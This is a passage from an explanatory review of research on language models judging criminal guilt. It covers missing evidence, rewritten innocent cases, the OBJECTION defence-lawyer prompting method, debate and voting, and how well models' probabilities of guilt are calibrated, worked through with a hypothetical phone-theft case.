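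Another of their experiments helps explain the result. In Chinese law, snatching property becomes robbery if the offender carries a weapon, so An and colleagues added a weapon to 200 cases of snatching. BERT kept the old charge in only 14.5% of cases when the weapon was a knife, but in 88% when it was a baton. It had apparently learned to associate the word "knife" with robbery without learning the legal rule about weapons.

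All five models predate today's chatbots, and a current model would easily recognise a baton as a weapon. Noticing that a necessary fact is missing is a different skill, and a model that knows the law better may still lack it.

### Facts that were absent and facts nobody recorded

An and colleagues counted "innocent" as the right answer after a deletion, but missing text doesn't establish innocence. The people in those 685 cases had been convicted, and the text was missing only because researchers had removed it. In a real file, a statement about intent may be missing because the suspect had no such intent or because the officer never asked.

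Two case files about the phone could both include footage of the man picking it up from the table. In one, the footage continues and shows him turning round at the station and walking back towards the café while he rings a number in the phone marked "Home". The other file ends when he picks the phone up, and nobody has examined what he did next.

A court should not convict on either file. The first contains evidence that the man did not intend to keep the phone. The second contains no evidence either way, which counts against the prosecution because it bears the burden of proof. Filling that gap with a generalisation, as a model might, would convict this man because most people who take a stranger's phone probably mean to keep it.

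Only the first file supports saying that he is innocent of theft. In the second, he may have been walking back to the café or messaging a buyer. The law presumes him innocent in both cases, but this presumption determines how the authorities must treat him and is not evidence of what he intended. An accurate answer to the second file is that the facts supplied do not establish theft, because they do not show whether he meant to keep the phone.

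The distinction between unproven guilt and innocence matters even though the man goes free either way. Hallam and Nealon's claims for compensation failed because doubt about their guilt was not proof of their innocence. The distinction also matters earlier in a case, when investigators can still look for the rest of the footage, because a model that answers "innocent" gives them no reason to look.

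### Rewriting guilty cases as innocent ones

*Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the facts of guilty cases so that they no longer amount to a crime. Its dataset, LJPIV, extends three collections of Chinese cases, including CAIL2018. A language model rewrote guilty cases so that one of the three stages failed, then checked its own work, and five annotators reviewed the results. The defendant is innocent in half of the finished cases.

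Existing legal models did badly, and even the best scored below 0.3 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese model built for legal work, was right on 61% of the guilty cases and 0% of the innocent ones.

Zhang and colleagues prompted models to work through the three stages in order, and also fine-tuned models to do so. Both approaches improved the predictions, especially for innocent cases, and the predictions also improved on collections that the models had not trained on.

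Accuracy on this dataset can mislead, because a model that always answered "innocent" would be right half the time. Its F1 would be 0.67 for "innocent" and 0 for every charge, so if a test had seven charges, the average over all eight labels would be about 0.08. One model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned to give a verdict directly, without the three stages, had accuracy near 50% and average F1 near 0.08 on one of the three collections. It had probably learned to answer "innocent" in almost every case.

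The three-stage prompts have two weaknesses. Only the first prompt could catch missing intent, so if the model wrongly accepted at that stage that the man meant to keep the phone, the later prompts, on justification and culpability, could not correct the error. Zhang and colleagues also count being deaf, mute or blind as grounds for innocence at the third stage. Article 19 of the Chinese code, in Refworld's *Part I General Provisions*, provides only that a deaf-mute or blind person who commits a crime may receive a lighter punishment or none. Such a person has still committed the crime, so a case labelled innocent on this ground is mislabelled.

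A rewritten case may also be easier to judge than a real one, because the rewriting adds a fact that points to innocence. Jeong and Lee found that a model fine-tuned on LJPIV labelled 82.93% of real South Korean acquittals as guilty.

### A bare accusation

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of case. They made 11,478 pairs from CAIL2018, each consisting of a guilty case and a version with one decisive fact changed. Two law students independently reviewed every candidate pair, and a law professor settled their disagreements. Wang and colleagues also took cases from two other collections and removed evidence without adding anything in its place. Under their instructions, a deleted fact could not be replaced with a statement that it never happened. They state that their labels concern whether the supplied facts establish the charge, not whether the defendant is factually innocent.

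The phone case would appear in four versions. The first would be the full account, including the footage and messages in which the man offers the phone for sale. The second would be shorter but omit only background, such as what he had ordered at the café. The third would omit the messages and any other evidence that he intended to keep the phone. The fourth would say only that the defendant is accused of theft. A model should find the charge established in the first two versions but not in the others. The second version tests whether a model simply treats short texts as weak cases.

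After fine-tuning on the pairs, the small open model Qwen3-8B reached a macro-F1 of 98.9% on other pairs, but it did worse when evidence was merely missing. On one of the two outside collections, its false guilty rate rose from 63% to 96.5%. This is probably because the innocent case in each pair contained a fact that pointed to innocence, such as an attack that justified self-defence. The model seems to have treated the lack of such a fact in a bare accusation as proof of guilt.

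Wang and colleagues also shortened 1,150 guilty cases from their own test set. This table shows the percentage of these cases in which each version of Qwen3-8B found the charge established.

| Version of the model | Accusation only | Some of the facts | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8 | 94.8 | 97.7 |
| Fine-tuned on pairs | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Edited with PROSE | 10.3 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

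The original model accepted a bare accusation almost as readily as a full account. PROSE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, makes a small permanent change to the model's internal numbers. The change is meant to lower the score for guilt when the charge fails, while disturbing correct answers as little as possible. It greatly reduced the errors on bare accusations, but the edited model rejected about one in seven fully supported charges. The method did less well on the outside collection, where the edited model still found the charge established in 49.5% of the cases that lacked sufficient evidence.

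Wang and colleagues tested only two small models, and a leading model would probably reject a bare accusation far more often. A case that omits only the evidence of intent is harder, because the rest of the story still looks like a theft.

A user can ask the model to go through the elements one at a time, quote the sentence that supports each, and mark it as supported, contradicted or not stated. Without the "not stated" option, a checklist may produce more false guilty verdicts. Jeong and Lee had a 7-billion-parameter model sort the facts under four headings, one of them mental state, before giving a verdict. Its false acquittal rate, the share of guilty cases that it labelled innocent, fell from 70% to 22%, but its false guilty rate rose from 30% to 56%. Adding the three stages to the headings left the false guilty rate at 53%. Their instructions allowed the model to infer the mental state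 from context, and a heading for it may encourage a model to supply an intent that the facts don't state. Requiring a quotation for each element should help, but Jeong and Lee did not test it.

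## Putting the defence case before a verdict is given

A model that works through a checklist of elements still has only the prosecution's account. At a trial, someone argues against that account before the court decides. Jeong and Lee's prompting method, OBJECTION, adds this step without extra training. One language model plays both judge and defence lawyer, and as judge it must read the lawyer's argument before giving a final answer.

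### How OBJECTION works

The method follows the three-stage test, so it begins with whether the facts make out the offence.

1. The model sorts the facts under four headings: the subject who acted, the object or victim, the act with its consequences, and the mental state.
2. As judge, it gives a first judgment on whether the offence is made out, ignoring any justification or excuse.
3. As defence lawyer, it reads that judgment and argues against it, quoting the facts. If it has no good argument, it may answer "No Objection".
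4. As judge again, it reads the facts, the first judgment and the defence argument, adopts only the defence points that fit the facts, and gives a revised judgment.
5. If the revised judgment favours the defendant, the process stops with an acquittal. Otherwise the model repeats steps 2 to 4 for unlawfulness and then for culpability.

Jeong and Lee illustrate the method with a death in Seogwipo, South Korea, in 2019. A 76-year-old man lost money at cards in the defendant's home, left in a rage and came back with a knife at about 2.26 a.m. Shouting that he would kill the defendant, he cut him on the abdomen and elbow. Someone took the knife and threw it onto the sofa. The defendant knocked the man to the floor, pressed a knee against his neck and called the police, and again six minutes later to ask why they had not come. He held his knee there for about ten minutes while the man struggled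 and kept threatening to kill him. The man died in hospital from the pressure on his neck.

Under the four headings, the ten minutes of pressure count as the act, and the two calls to the police count as evidence of the defendant's mental state. Assessing the act and the mental state separately should make the model less likely to treat the death as proof that he meant to kill.

At the second stage, the first judgment was that the killing was not justified, because the danger had ended once the man lost the knife and ten minutes on an elderly man's neck was excessive. The defence argument was that the man was still struggling and making threats, that the defendant held him only until the police arrived, and that the man had started the fight. The revised judgment was that the killing was justified as self-defence, so the process ended before reaching culpability.

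The facts of the case did not change between the two judgments. The defence drew attention to the threats and the calls, which the first judgment had neglected. But it also overstated its case by claiming that the defendant had no other safe way to restrain the man, when whoever took the knife might have been able to help. A prosecutor could have pointed this out at a trial, but OBJECTION does not let the prosecution reply.

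### Real acquittals from South Korea

To test the method, Jeong and Lee built a dataset called Natural Innocent from 3,412 real first-instance judgments of South Korean criminal courts. They used first-instance judgments because those describe the facts most fully. The courts convicted in 1,291 cases and acquitted in 2,121. They found the acquittals by searching for phrases such as "lack of proof of crime" and "self-defense", and a police investigator checked the ground for each. The offence was not made out in 1,464 cases, the act was justified in 431, and the defendant was not culpable in 226.

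They measured two kinds of error:

False guilty rate = innocent cases labelled guilty ÷ all innocent cases

False acquittal rate = guilty cases labelled innocent ÷ all guilty cases

In this dataset, "innocent" means that the court acquitted the defendant. The table gives the false guilty rate, then the false acquittal rate, both as percentages. The structured prompt uses the four headings and the three stages without a lawyer. In self-critique, the model criticises and revises its own answer. In debate, several copies of the model exchange arguments.

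| Model | Structured prompt | Self-critique | Debate | OBJECTION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49 / 9.99 | 86.28 / 2.87 | 42.95 / 5.34 | 16.69 / 31.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73 / 45.08 | 78.55 / 16.89 | 7.69 / 70.72 | 46.39 / 19.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19 / 1.16 | 79.73 / 0.15 | 37.01 / 50.74 | 29.89 / 36.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.71 / not given | not given | 54.92 / not given | 58.46 / not given |
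| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.75 / not given | not given | 68.41 / not given | 61.95 / not given |

With the structured prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, labelled about 1,792 of the acquitted defendants guilty. With OBJECTION, it labelled 354 of them guilty, but the number of convicted defendants it wrongly cleared rose from 129 to 404. OBJECTION therefore made fewer errors in total on this dataset, where 62% of the defendants were acquitted, but real courts acquit far fewer. If a court acquitted 50 of every 1,000 defendants, the same error rates would mean 8 false guilty labels with OBJECTION and 42 with the structured prompt, and 297 false acquittals with OBJECTION and 95 with the structured prompt.

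Jeong and Lee's headline comparison is between OBJECTION and the model fine-tuned on LJPIV, the cases rewritten by Zhang and colleagues. OBJECTION's false guilty rate was 16.69%, compared with 82.93% for the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned model is a weak baseline, because it also cleared 50.12% of the convicted defendants, which made its verdicts worse than chance.

Two cases that Jeong and Lee print side by side suggest why the fine-tuned model failed. In the rewritten case, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, "for the purpose of preventing her from jumping off the building", then locks the door and leaves. In the real one, a driver grapples with a passenger who has just punched him, both fall, and the passenger dies of a head injury. A model that has learned to look for a stated innocent purpose will find it in the first case but may miss the defence in the second. The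 fine-tuned model had also trained on only 1,120 cases, all from Chinese collections, so the change of country may explain some of the failure.

The Korean cases have their own problems. The account of the driver describes the passenger as stronger and more aggressive and says that the driver was trying to restrain him. That reads more like a court's finding than a prosecutor's allegation, and it gives a model a considerable hint. Where a court acquitted for lack of proof, the description may instead suggest guilt, because the charge may describe a complete crime while the weakness lies in evidence that the model is not given. A model that acquits in such a case probably does so for different reasons from the court's.

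The method looks much less dependable with the other models. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding the lawyer raised the false guilty rate, which it was meant to lower, from 36.73% to 46.39%, though false acquittals fell by more than half. With GPT-4.1-mini, the false guilty rate fell only from 59.71% to 58.46%, and plain debate did slightly better. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 76.75% to 61.95%, so most of the acquitted defendants were still labelled guilty. Without false acquittal rates for these two commercial models, it is also impossible to tell whether the improvement came with more false acquittals.

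Both commercial models got better at naming the correct ground for a verdict, with GPT-4.1-mini's F1 score rising from 0.08 to 0.34. Its false guilty rate on rewritten cases from CAIL2018 also fell, from 40.36% to 21.43%, so success on artificial cases was a poor guide to performance on real ones.

### What the lawyer role changes

Jeong and Lee also ran an ablation, removing or replacing parts of the method one at a time. They used Qwen-2.5-7B on rewritten cases from two Chinese collections, ELAM and CAIL2018. Each cell again gives the false guilty rate, then the false acquittal rate.

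| Version | ELAM | CAIL2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23.20 / 21.60 | 10.71 / 33.93 |
| No lawyer | 38.80 / 2.00 | 27.86 / 37.14 |
| Neutral critic in place of the lawyer | 56.40 / 2.00 | 55.71 / 5.71 |
| No four headings | 8.00 / 62.40 | 13.21 / 42.14 |
| No three stages | 34.80 / 68.00 | 31.07 / 72.14 |
| LJPIV model with a lawyer added | 0.40 / 99.60 | 0.00 / 98.93 |

Adding a neutral critic to check the reasoning gave worse results than having no second role. The critic seems to have approved whatever account it received. The benefit therefore came from giving the second role a side to argue. The lawyer also needed the headings and the stages to keep its argument tied to particular facts. Without them, the model cleared most of the guilty on ELAM.

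On ELAM, the lawyer lowered the false guilty rate by about 16 percentage points and raised the false acquittal rate by about 20. Jeong and Lee conclude that it acts as "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer", meaning that it mostly raises the model's threshold for a guilty verdict. On CAIL2018, however, both errors fell when the lawyer was present, so it may also improve the model's reasoning somewhat.

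Changing the lawyer's instructions had a similarly large effect. When Jeong and Lee made them milder, Qwen's false guilty rate on the Korean cases rose from 16.69% to 58.84%. The lower rate therefore depends partly on how strongly the prompt tells the lawyer to argue for the defendant. How strong that instruction should be depends on whether false guilty or false not-guilty verdicts matter more.

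Of the 404 false acquittals, 370 happened at the first stage, and in roughly 68% of those the model found every element satisfied in its reasoning but labelled the offence as not made out. These acquittals came from errors in reporting the answer rather than from the defence case. The breakdown covers only convicted defendants. If Qwen made the same error with acquitted defendants, some of its correct answers were accidents too. Jeong and Lee add that the inconsistency is much rarer in the commercial models, which are also the models where OBJECTION achieved relatively little on real acquittals. This doesn't prove that reporting errors produced Qwen's low false guilty rate, but the possibility is worth checking.

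Other false acquittals look more like errors of judgment. Of the 404, 171 were assault and injury cases, in which the model typically gave too much credit to a claim of self-defence in a fight that both people had joined. Another 104 were fraud or embezzlement cases, in which it tended to accept a denial of intent that nothing else supported.

Jeong and Lee also asked serving police investigators to rate the defence arguments in 50 of the Korean cases, without knowing which method had produced them. OBJECTION's arguments averaged 4.42 out of 5, against 2.87 for those from the debate method. They scored highest, at 4.86, for staying within the facts. These ratings are encouraging because investigators might be expected to resist a defence argument. But they rated the arguments, not the verdicts, and a persuasive defence of a guilty person would also score well. Defence lawyers and judges might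 have applied different standards.

A user can try the same sequence on the man who took a phone from a café table. After the model gives its first view, the user asks it to argue for the man, quoting only the supplied facts, and then to judge again. If the file contains only footage of the taking, the defence should point out that nothing shows he meant to keep the phone. If it also contains messages offering the phone for sale, "No Objection" may be the right answer on intent. The user should then check that the final label follows from the reasons given for it, because Qwen's labels often did not.

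### Self-critique, debate and voting

Asking a model to check its own answer is simpler than simulating a defence lawyer, but in Jeong and Lee's test this self-critique did not help acquitted defendants. Compared with the structured prompt, it slightly raised Qwen's false guilty rate and more than doubled Llama's. OBJECTION had a significantly lower false guilty rate than self-critique in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Compared with debate, OBJECTION's rate was lower in three combinations, higher in three, and not clearly different in the other three. The three combinations where it was higher all used Llama, with which debate also cleared most of the people whom the Korean courts had convicted.

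The debate method comes from *Debate-Feedback* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025). In the original design, two agents argue opposing positions and a separately trained model estimates how reliable each argument is. A judge model then updates its prediction, giving some weight to its earlier answer to limit the effect of one bad round. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy in predicting who won American cases from 64% to 67%. Chen, Mao and colleagues warn that simple debate can make legal predictions worse, because agents arguing for opposite parties rarely reach agreement. Jeong and Lee describe the debaters as receiving identical prompts and differing only through random sampling, but they also report switching random sampling off in every experiment. Their comparison may therefore understate what the original design can do.

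*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate among identical agents. It treats an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose five agents each put a weight of 7 on "guilty" and 3 on "innocent", so that each answers "guilty" 70% of the time. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for every answer. On average, 3.5 answers are "guilty" and 1.5 are "innocent", so the weights become 10.5 and 4.5 and the belief in guilt is still 70%.

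More generally, if *a* is the weight on "guilty", *b* the weight on "innocent" and *n* the number of answers read, the belief in guilt is *p* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). The expected belief after a round is

(*a* + *np*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. A particular debate may drift towards guilt or innocence, but on average the agents get no closer to the truth.

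Choi and colleagues found that majority voting among independent answers accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate. On seven general benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% after two rounds of debate in which every agent saw every answer, and 76.9% with a majority vote. But voting makes the most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. If five independent agents each have a 70% chance of calling an innocent man guilty, the majority will call him guilty about 84% of the time. Running the same biased prompt several times and counting the answers could therefore make the bias worse while making the verdict look more certain.

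Adding a defence lawyer avoids the martingale because the lawyer pushes the model's belief in one direction. Choi and colleagues similarly improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones. But a defence lawyer pushes towards innocence whether or not the defendant is innocent. This improves verdicts if the model starts out too ready to convict and worsens them if it doesn't. Verdicts got worse when Jeong and Lee added a lawyer to the LJPIV model.

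### Simulated courtrooms

*ASP2LJ* (2025) gives both sides a lawyer. Models acting as the two lawyers first argue invented cases over three rounds. GPT-4o scores their arguments for legal citation, logic and depth, and the lawyers learn from the best and worst attempts. A judge model then reads their arguments about a real case. On first-instance criminal cases, the system named the right charge 89.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the small model underlying it. Better arguments may therefore help a judge model choose a charge. The tests also covered prison terms, fines and law articles, but they did not measure how often the system convicted an innocent person.

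*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compared a simulated trial with records of human trials. Excluding draws, three legal experts preferred the simulated defence lawyer over the human one in more than 95% of comparisons on rebutting evidence and protecting the defendant's rights. This again measures the quality of the argument, and a court that hears an excellent defence may still convict wrongly.

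In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues present LexGuard, a system that takes the final decision away from the language model. A prosecution agent and a defence agent each extract facts from the case, link every fact to a passage of text and propose laws that might apply. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, then tests the facts against the law's requirements. A moving plea for the defendant should have no effect unless it supplies a fact that the law requires. But the agents still choose and interpret the facts, so if both wrongly accept that the defendant had a certain intention, the error would pass the check. An earlier paper on this approach, *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025), found that switching off the attorney module, which left only the prosecution's view of the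 case, made the system less accurate on general provisions of the law and on sentences. These results don't measure how often the system wrongly finds defendants guilty.

### Evidence from models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a test of a separate defence lawyer that reports both error rates for a model released in 2026. Newer models probably still need some correction. When Lu and colleagues reduced their task to whether to prosecute, five leading models had F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.65 for the cases that prosecutors had dropped, far below their scores for prosecutions.

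The closest test is *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), which studied how a defendant's statement changes models' verdicts. Wu had GPT-5.4 write 500 deliberately debatable American cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played jurors with different backgrounds and decided each case with and without the statement. For most models, between 70% and 80% of verdicts stayed the same. Fifteen of the twenty became harsher on average after the statement. Claude Opus 4.6 moved to a lighter verdict in 7.9% of decisions and to a heavier one in 13.7%. Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient, with 15.0% lighter and 5.3% heavier.

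Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission. Others changed their verdict when the defendant's statement gave them a legal reason to. For example, a woman accused of concealing a murder weapon explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation. Twelve American volunteers who judged 25 of the cases behaved much like the models. Of their verdicts, 70% stayed the same, 17% became heavier and 13% became lighter.

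Wu wanted the statements to move a jury, whereas OBJECTION's lawyer has to attack a particular stage of the case against the defendant. The difference matters when a prompt includes a suspect's own words. "I'm so sorry, I was going to give it back" contains an apology, which a model may count as a confession, and a claim about intent, which could defeat a charge of theft. It is probably safer to state the claim about intent separately and ask the model what evidence supports or contradicts it.

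## Asking for a probability and testing whether it can be trusted

A label such as "guilty" doesn't show how close the decision was. A model may give the same label to the man with the phone whether the file contains messages offering it for sale or only footage of him picking it up. Asking for a probability should show the difference, as long as the question names the event. "80% guilty" could mean the chance that he took the phone, that he meant to keep it, or that a court will convict him. If the model gives a 95% chance that he took the phone and a 70% chance that, if he took it, he meant to keep it, the chance of both is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. Someone who asked only whether he took it and read the answer as the probability of theft would overestimate that probability by almost 30 percentage points.

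### A hundred imagined cases

A single case cannot show whether a model's probability of guilt is reliable. When a model gives an 80% probability of guilt, the man should turn out to be innocent one time in five. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses that calibration is a property of groups of predictions. It does not show whether any single answer is right.

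Suppose a model gives a probability of guilt in 100 theft cases, and we somehow learn the truth about each.

| Stated probability of guilt | Cases | Guilty | Share guilty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 10 points |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 points |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

This model is overconfident. Of the 40 people to whom it gives a 90% chance of guilt, ten are innocent, when there should be about four. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of cases:

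(30 × 0.10 + 10 × 0 + 20 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.15) ÷ 100 = 0.13

Real models give many different probabilities, so researchers sort them into bins, often 10 or 15, before calculating the calibration error. The error depends on the choice of bins and comes out too high when each bin has few cases. *TypedBench* (2026) therefore compares each model's error with the error a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the same items. For the table, that chance error is about 0.06, so luck alone would not normally produce 0.13.

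A worse weakness of the measure is that a program can score perfectly without reading the files. Half of these 100 people are guilty, so a program that gave everyone 50% would have a calibration error of zero. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) notes that a model is calibrated by definition if it gives everyone the base rate, the share of the group for whom the answer is yes. In a country that convicts nearly every defendant, a program could forecast a 99.9% chance of conviction every time and score very well.

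The Brier score also takes account of how well the model tells cases apart. For each case, it squares the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting guilt as 1 and innocence as 0, and then averages the results. Giving 90% to a guilty person costs 0.01, and giving it to an innocent one costs 0.81. Adding up each row of the table gives

(5.10 + 2.40 + 5.80 + 8.40) ÷ 100 = 0.217

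Lower is better, and giving everyone 50% would score 0.25, so the model does slightly better than a program that reads nothing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) sets out the classical way to split the score:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.020 − 0.053 + 0.250

The calibration term is the average squared gap. Resolution measures how much the share of guilty people varies between the rows, and uncertainty depends only on the mix of cases. Correcting the model's numbers, by replacing 90% with 75% and so on, would remove the calibration term but improve the score only to 0.197. Most of the error comes from the model's limited ability to tell guilty people from innocent ones, which correcting the numbers can't fix.

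Many researchers measure the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose, instead of its probability of guilt. That can entirely hide a bias toward guilt. For example, a model might give a 90% probability of guilt to 50 people, of whom 40 are guilty, and 10% to another 50, all innocent. It overstates guilt by ten percentage points in both groups. But it is 90% confident in each of its 100 answers and 90 of them are right, so its calibration error on the chosen answers is zero. Tests of judgments of guilt and similar judgments should therefore use the probability of guilt.

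### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated runs

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) calls the reply a verbalized probability, which may be a number such as "61%" or a phrase such as "medium confidence". Asking works with any chatbot, but the model produces the number the same way as the rest of its text.

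Someone with access to the model's internal scores can instead read its token probabilities, the probability it assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. If "guilty" has 0.72 and "innocent" has 0.18, the probability of "guilty", ignoring all other words, is 0.72 ÷ 0.90, or 80%. These figures are often too extreme. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of each probability by a constant and converts the results back into probabilities that sum to 1. Developers choose the constant using questions with known answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o on factual multiple-choice questions, which gave a calibration error of 0.046. With only two possible answers, that constant would turn 98% into 72%.

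The correction cannot change a probability that the system has already rounded to 1.00, whatever constant is used. Jev, a commercial "decision model", returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that Jev put exactly 1.00 on one option in about three quarters of its answers.

A third method is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. If seven runs out of ten answer "guilty", the probability is 70%. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) used a version of this on questions of American law, comparing ten sampled answers with the model's default answer. The models, now old, were poorly calibrated, though rescaling generally helped. As with majority voting, counting doesn't remove a consistent bias toward "guilty". Repeated runs do have an advantage over token probabilities when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning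 can differ between runs. Within a single run, the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it, so the token probability is probably close to 100% whatever the evidence.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with scaled token probabilities in four models that answered without reasoning first. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence, and was told only afterwards that it could either send the answer to a user or withhold it. Kumaran then took pairs of one right and one wrong answer and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence, which would be 50% by chance. The right answer had the higher token probability in 62% to 80% of pairs, depending on the model and the test, and the higher stated confidence in 51% to 68%. On one test, Gemma 4 stated a confidence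 of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so a user could not use the number to tell which of those answers were right.

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would send its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran also statistically removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would send its answer but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence followed the same pattern in four models that do reason before answering. "I am 95% sure he is guilty" may therefore mainly indicate that the model is ready to stand by its answer.

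Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both comparisons test how well confidence ranks answers, though people sometimes describe such results as showing that stated confidence is less well calibrated. A model whose stated numbers rank cases badly could still have a low calibration error, like the program that gives everyone 50%.

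### Confidence when the right answer is missing

A case file that lacks evidence of intent resembles a multiple-choice question without a correct option. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on questions of this kind, though they were about legal holdings rather than guilt. A holding is what a court decided on a point of law. Each item showed a passage from an American judgment that cited an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to choose the missing holding from five candidates. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer became a sixth option, "none of these".

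In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. When an item had no correct holding, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. Its calibration error across all items was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models.

The main study asked only for an answer, and the six text-writing models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no correct holding. They ran at low reasoning settings, so a stronger model at a higher setting might do better. Jev had the lowest error rate on these items, 30%, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the items that had a correct holding.

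The closest parallel in the phone case is the file whose footage stops when the man picks up the phone, leaving his intention unknown. If a model handles that file as GPT-6 Luna handled holdings, it will pick theft as the closest match and give it a high probability. Nobody has shown that a model would do this, but users have reason not to treat a high probability as a sign that the evidence is complete.

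Training can greatly improve calibration. Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 items with their correct answers, and its calibration error, measured from token probabilities, fell from 0.504 to 0.023. Although the fine-tuned model's probabilities were close to its actual accuracy on average, it still chose a holding in 38% of the items where none was correct.

Calibration learned on one subject may not help much on another. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models how probable scientific hypotheses were, given some evidence. Without special training, GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5 had worse Brier scores than they would have had by always answering 50%. Models trained to give accurate probabilities did much better. In an unfamiliar field, their probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but the models lost much of their ability to tell true hypotheses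 from false ones. The same could happen to a model calibrated on theft cases and then used on fraud cases.

### What researchers have measured in court cases

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well calibrated language models' probabilities are on criminal verdicts. Papers on predicting charges usually report how often the model's answer was right. *VERDICT* (2026), for instance, uses accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and whether the right answer was among the model's top two. Jeong and Lee added separate error rates for guilty and innocent defendants, which matter more for the accused but don't test whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

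The closest work concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether a state has violated someone's rights. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) trained older models on the court's cases and found that the larger ones were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested newer models on 200 cases, in half of which the court had found a violation. The models read the facts from the finished judgments and gave a probability of violation.

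| Model | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.158 | 0.197 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.205 | 0.207 |

Both models did slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would score. With only 200 cases in ten bins, chance accounts for some of the calibration error. A program trained on 9,000 earlier cases, which only weighed the words in each paragraph, ranked the cases about as well as either model. Saka works for a legal AI company, but these results don't make a strong case for predicting verdicts.

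Saka also tried to improve the probabilities by combining the evidence with a formula, which failed badly in one case. National courts had rejected an elderly man's paternity claim as out of time, and the European court found a violation. Opus gave the whole case a 70% chance of violation and scored each of the nine paragraphs of facts separately, between 56% and 97%. The formula started from the share of violations in the training cases, 89.8%, and treated each paragraph as independent evidence. Any paragraph that scored below 89.8% therefore lowered the probability of a violation, which ended at 12%. Starting from 50%, the same formula would have produced more than 99.999%, because it ignores the overlap between the paragraphs. Over the 200 cases, a system that included this formula raised the calibration error to about 0.46 for both models.

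A user who asks a model to start from a base rate and update on each fact risks both errors. In the phone case, the man's walking quickly, looking over his shoulder and avoiding the waiter may all be signs of the same nervousness, so updating on each separately could count the same evidence more than once. The presumption of innocence also bears on the choice of base rate, although it doesn't supply a number. A conviction rate of 99.9% is a reasonable start for forecasting a verdict, but using it to judge whether this man stole the phone would count the charge itself as very strong evidence against him.

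Much larger datasets exist for civil lawsuits. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, collected 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 American cases. At each document, their system forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record at that point. A language model extracted information from the documents, but the probabilities came from a conventional statistical method trained on the earlier cases and tested on the later ones.

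The forecasts were right for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When the system gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave a loss a probability that high, it was right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty received a forecast this confident. GPT-6 Luna was about as confident when it was wrong about holdings. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the civil system had learned its probabilities from thousands of known outcomes.

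Lera and colleagues compared the full system with a simpler one that lacked the text of the filings and the records of judges and law firms. The extra material improved forecasts in the clearer cases but made almost no difference in the most uncertain ones. Forecasts also did not become more certain as documents accumulated, once the researchers adjusted for the length of the case. If criminal cases are similar, a model that reports 95% in most disputed cases is probably overconfident, even when the case file is long.

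### Verdicts as imperfect labels

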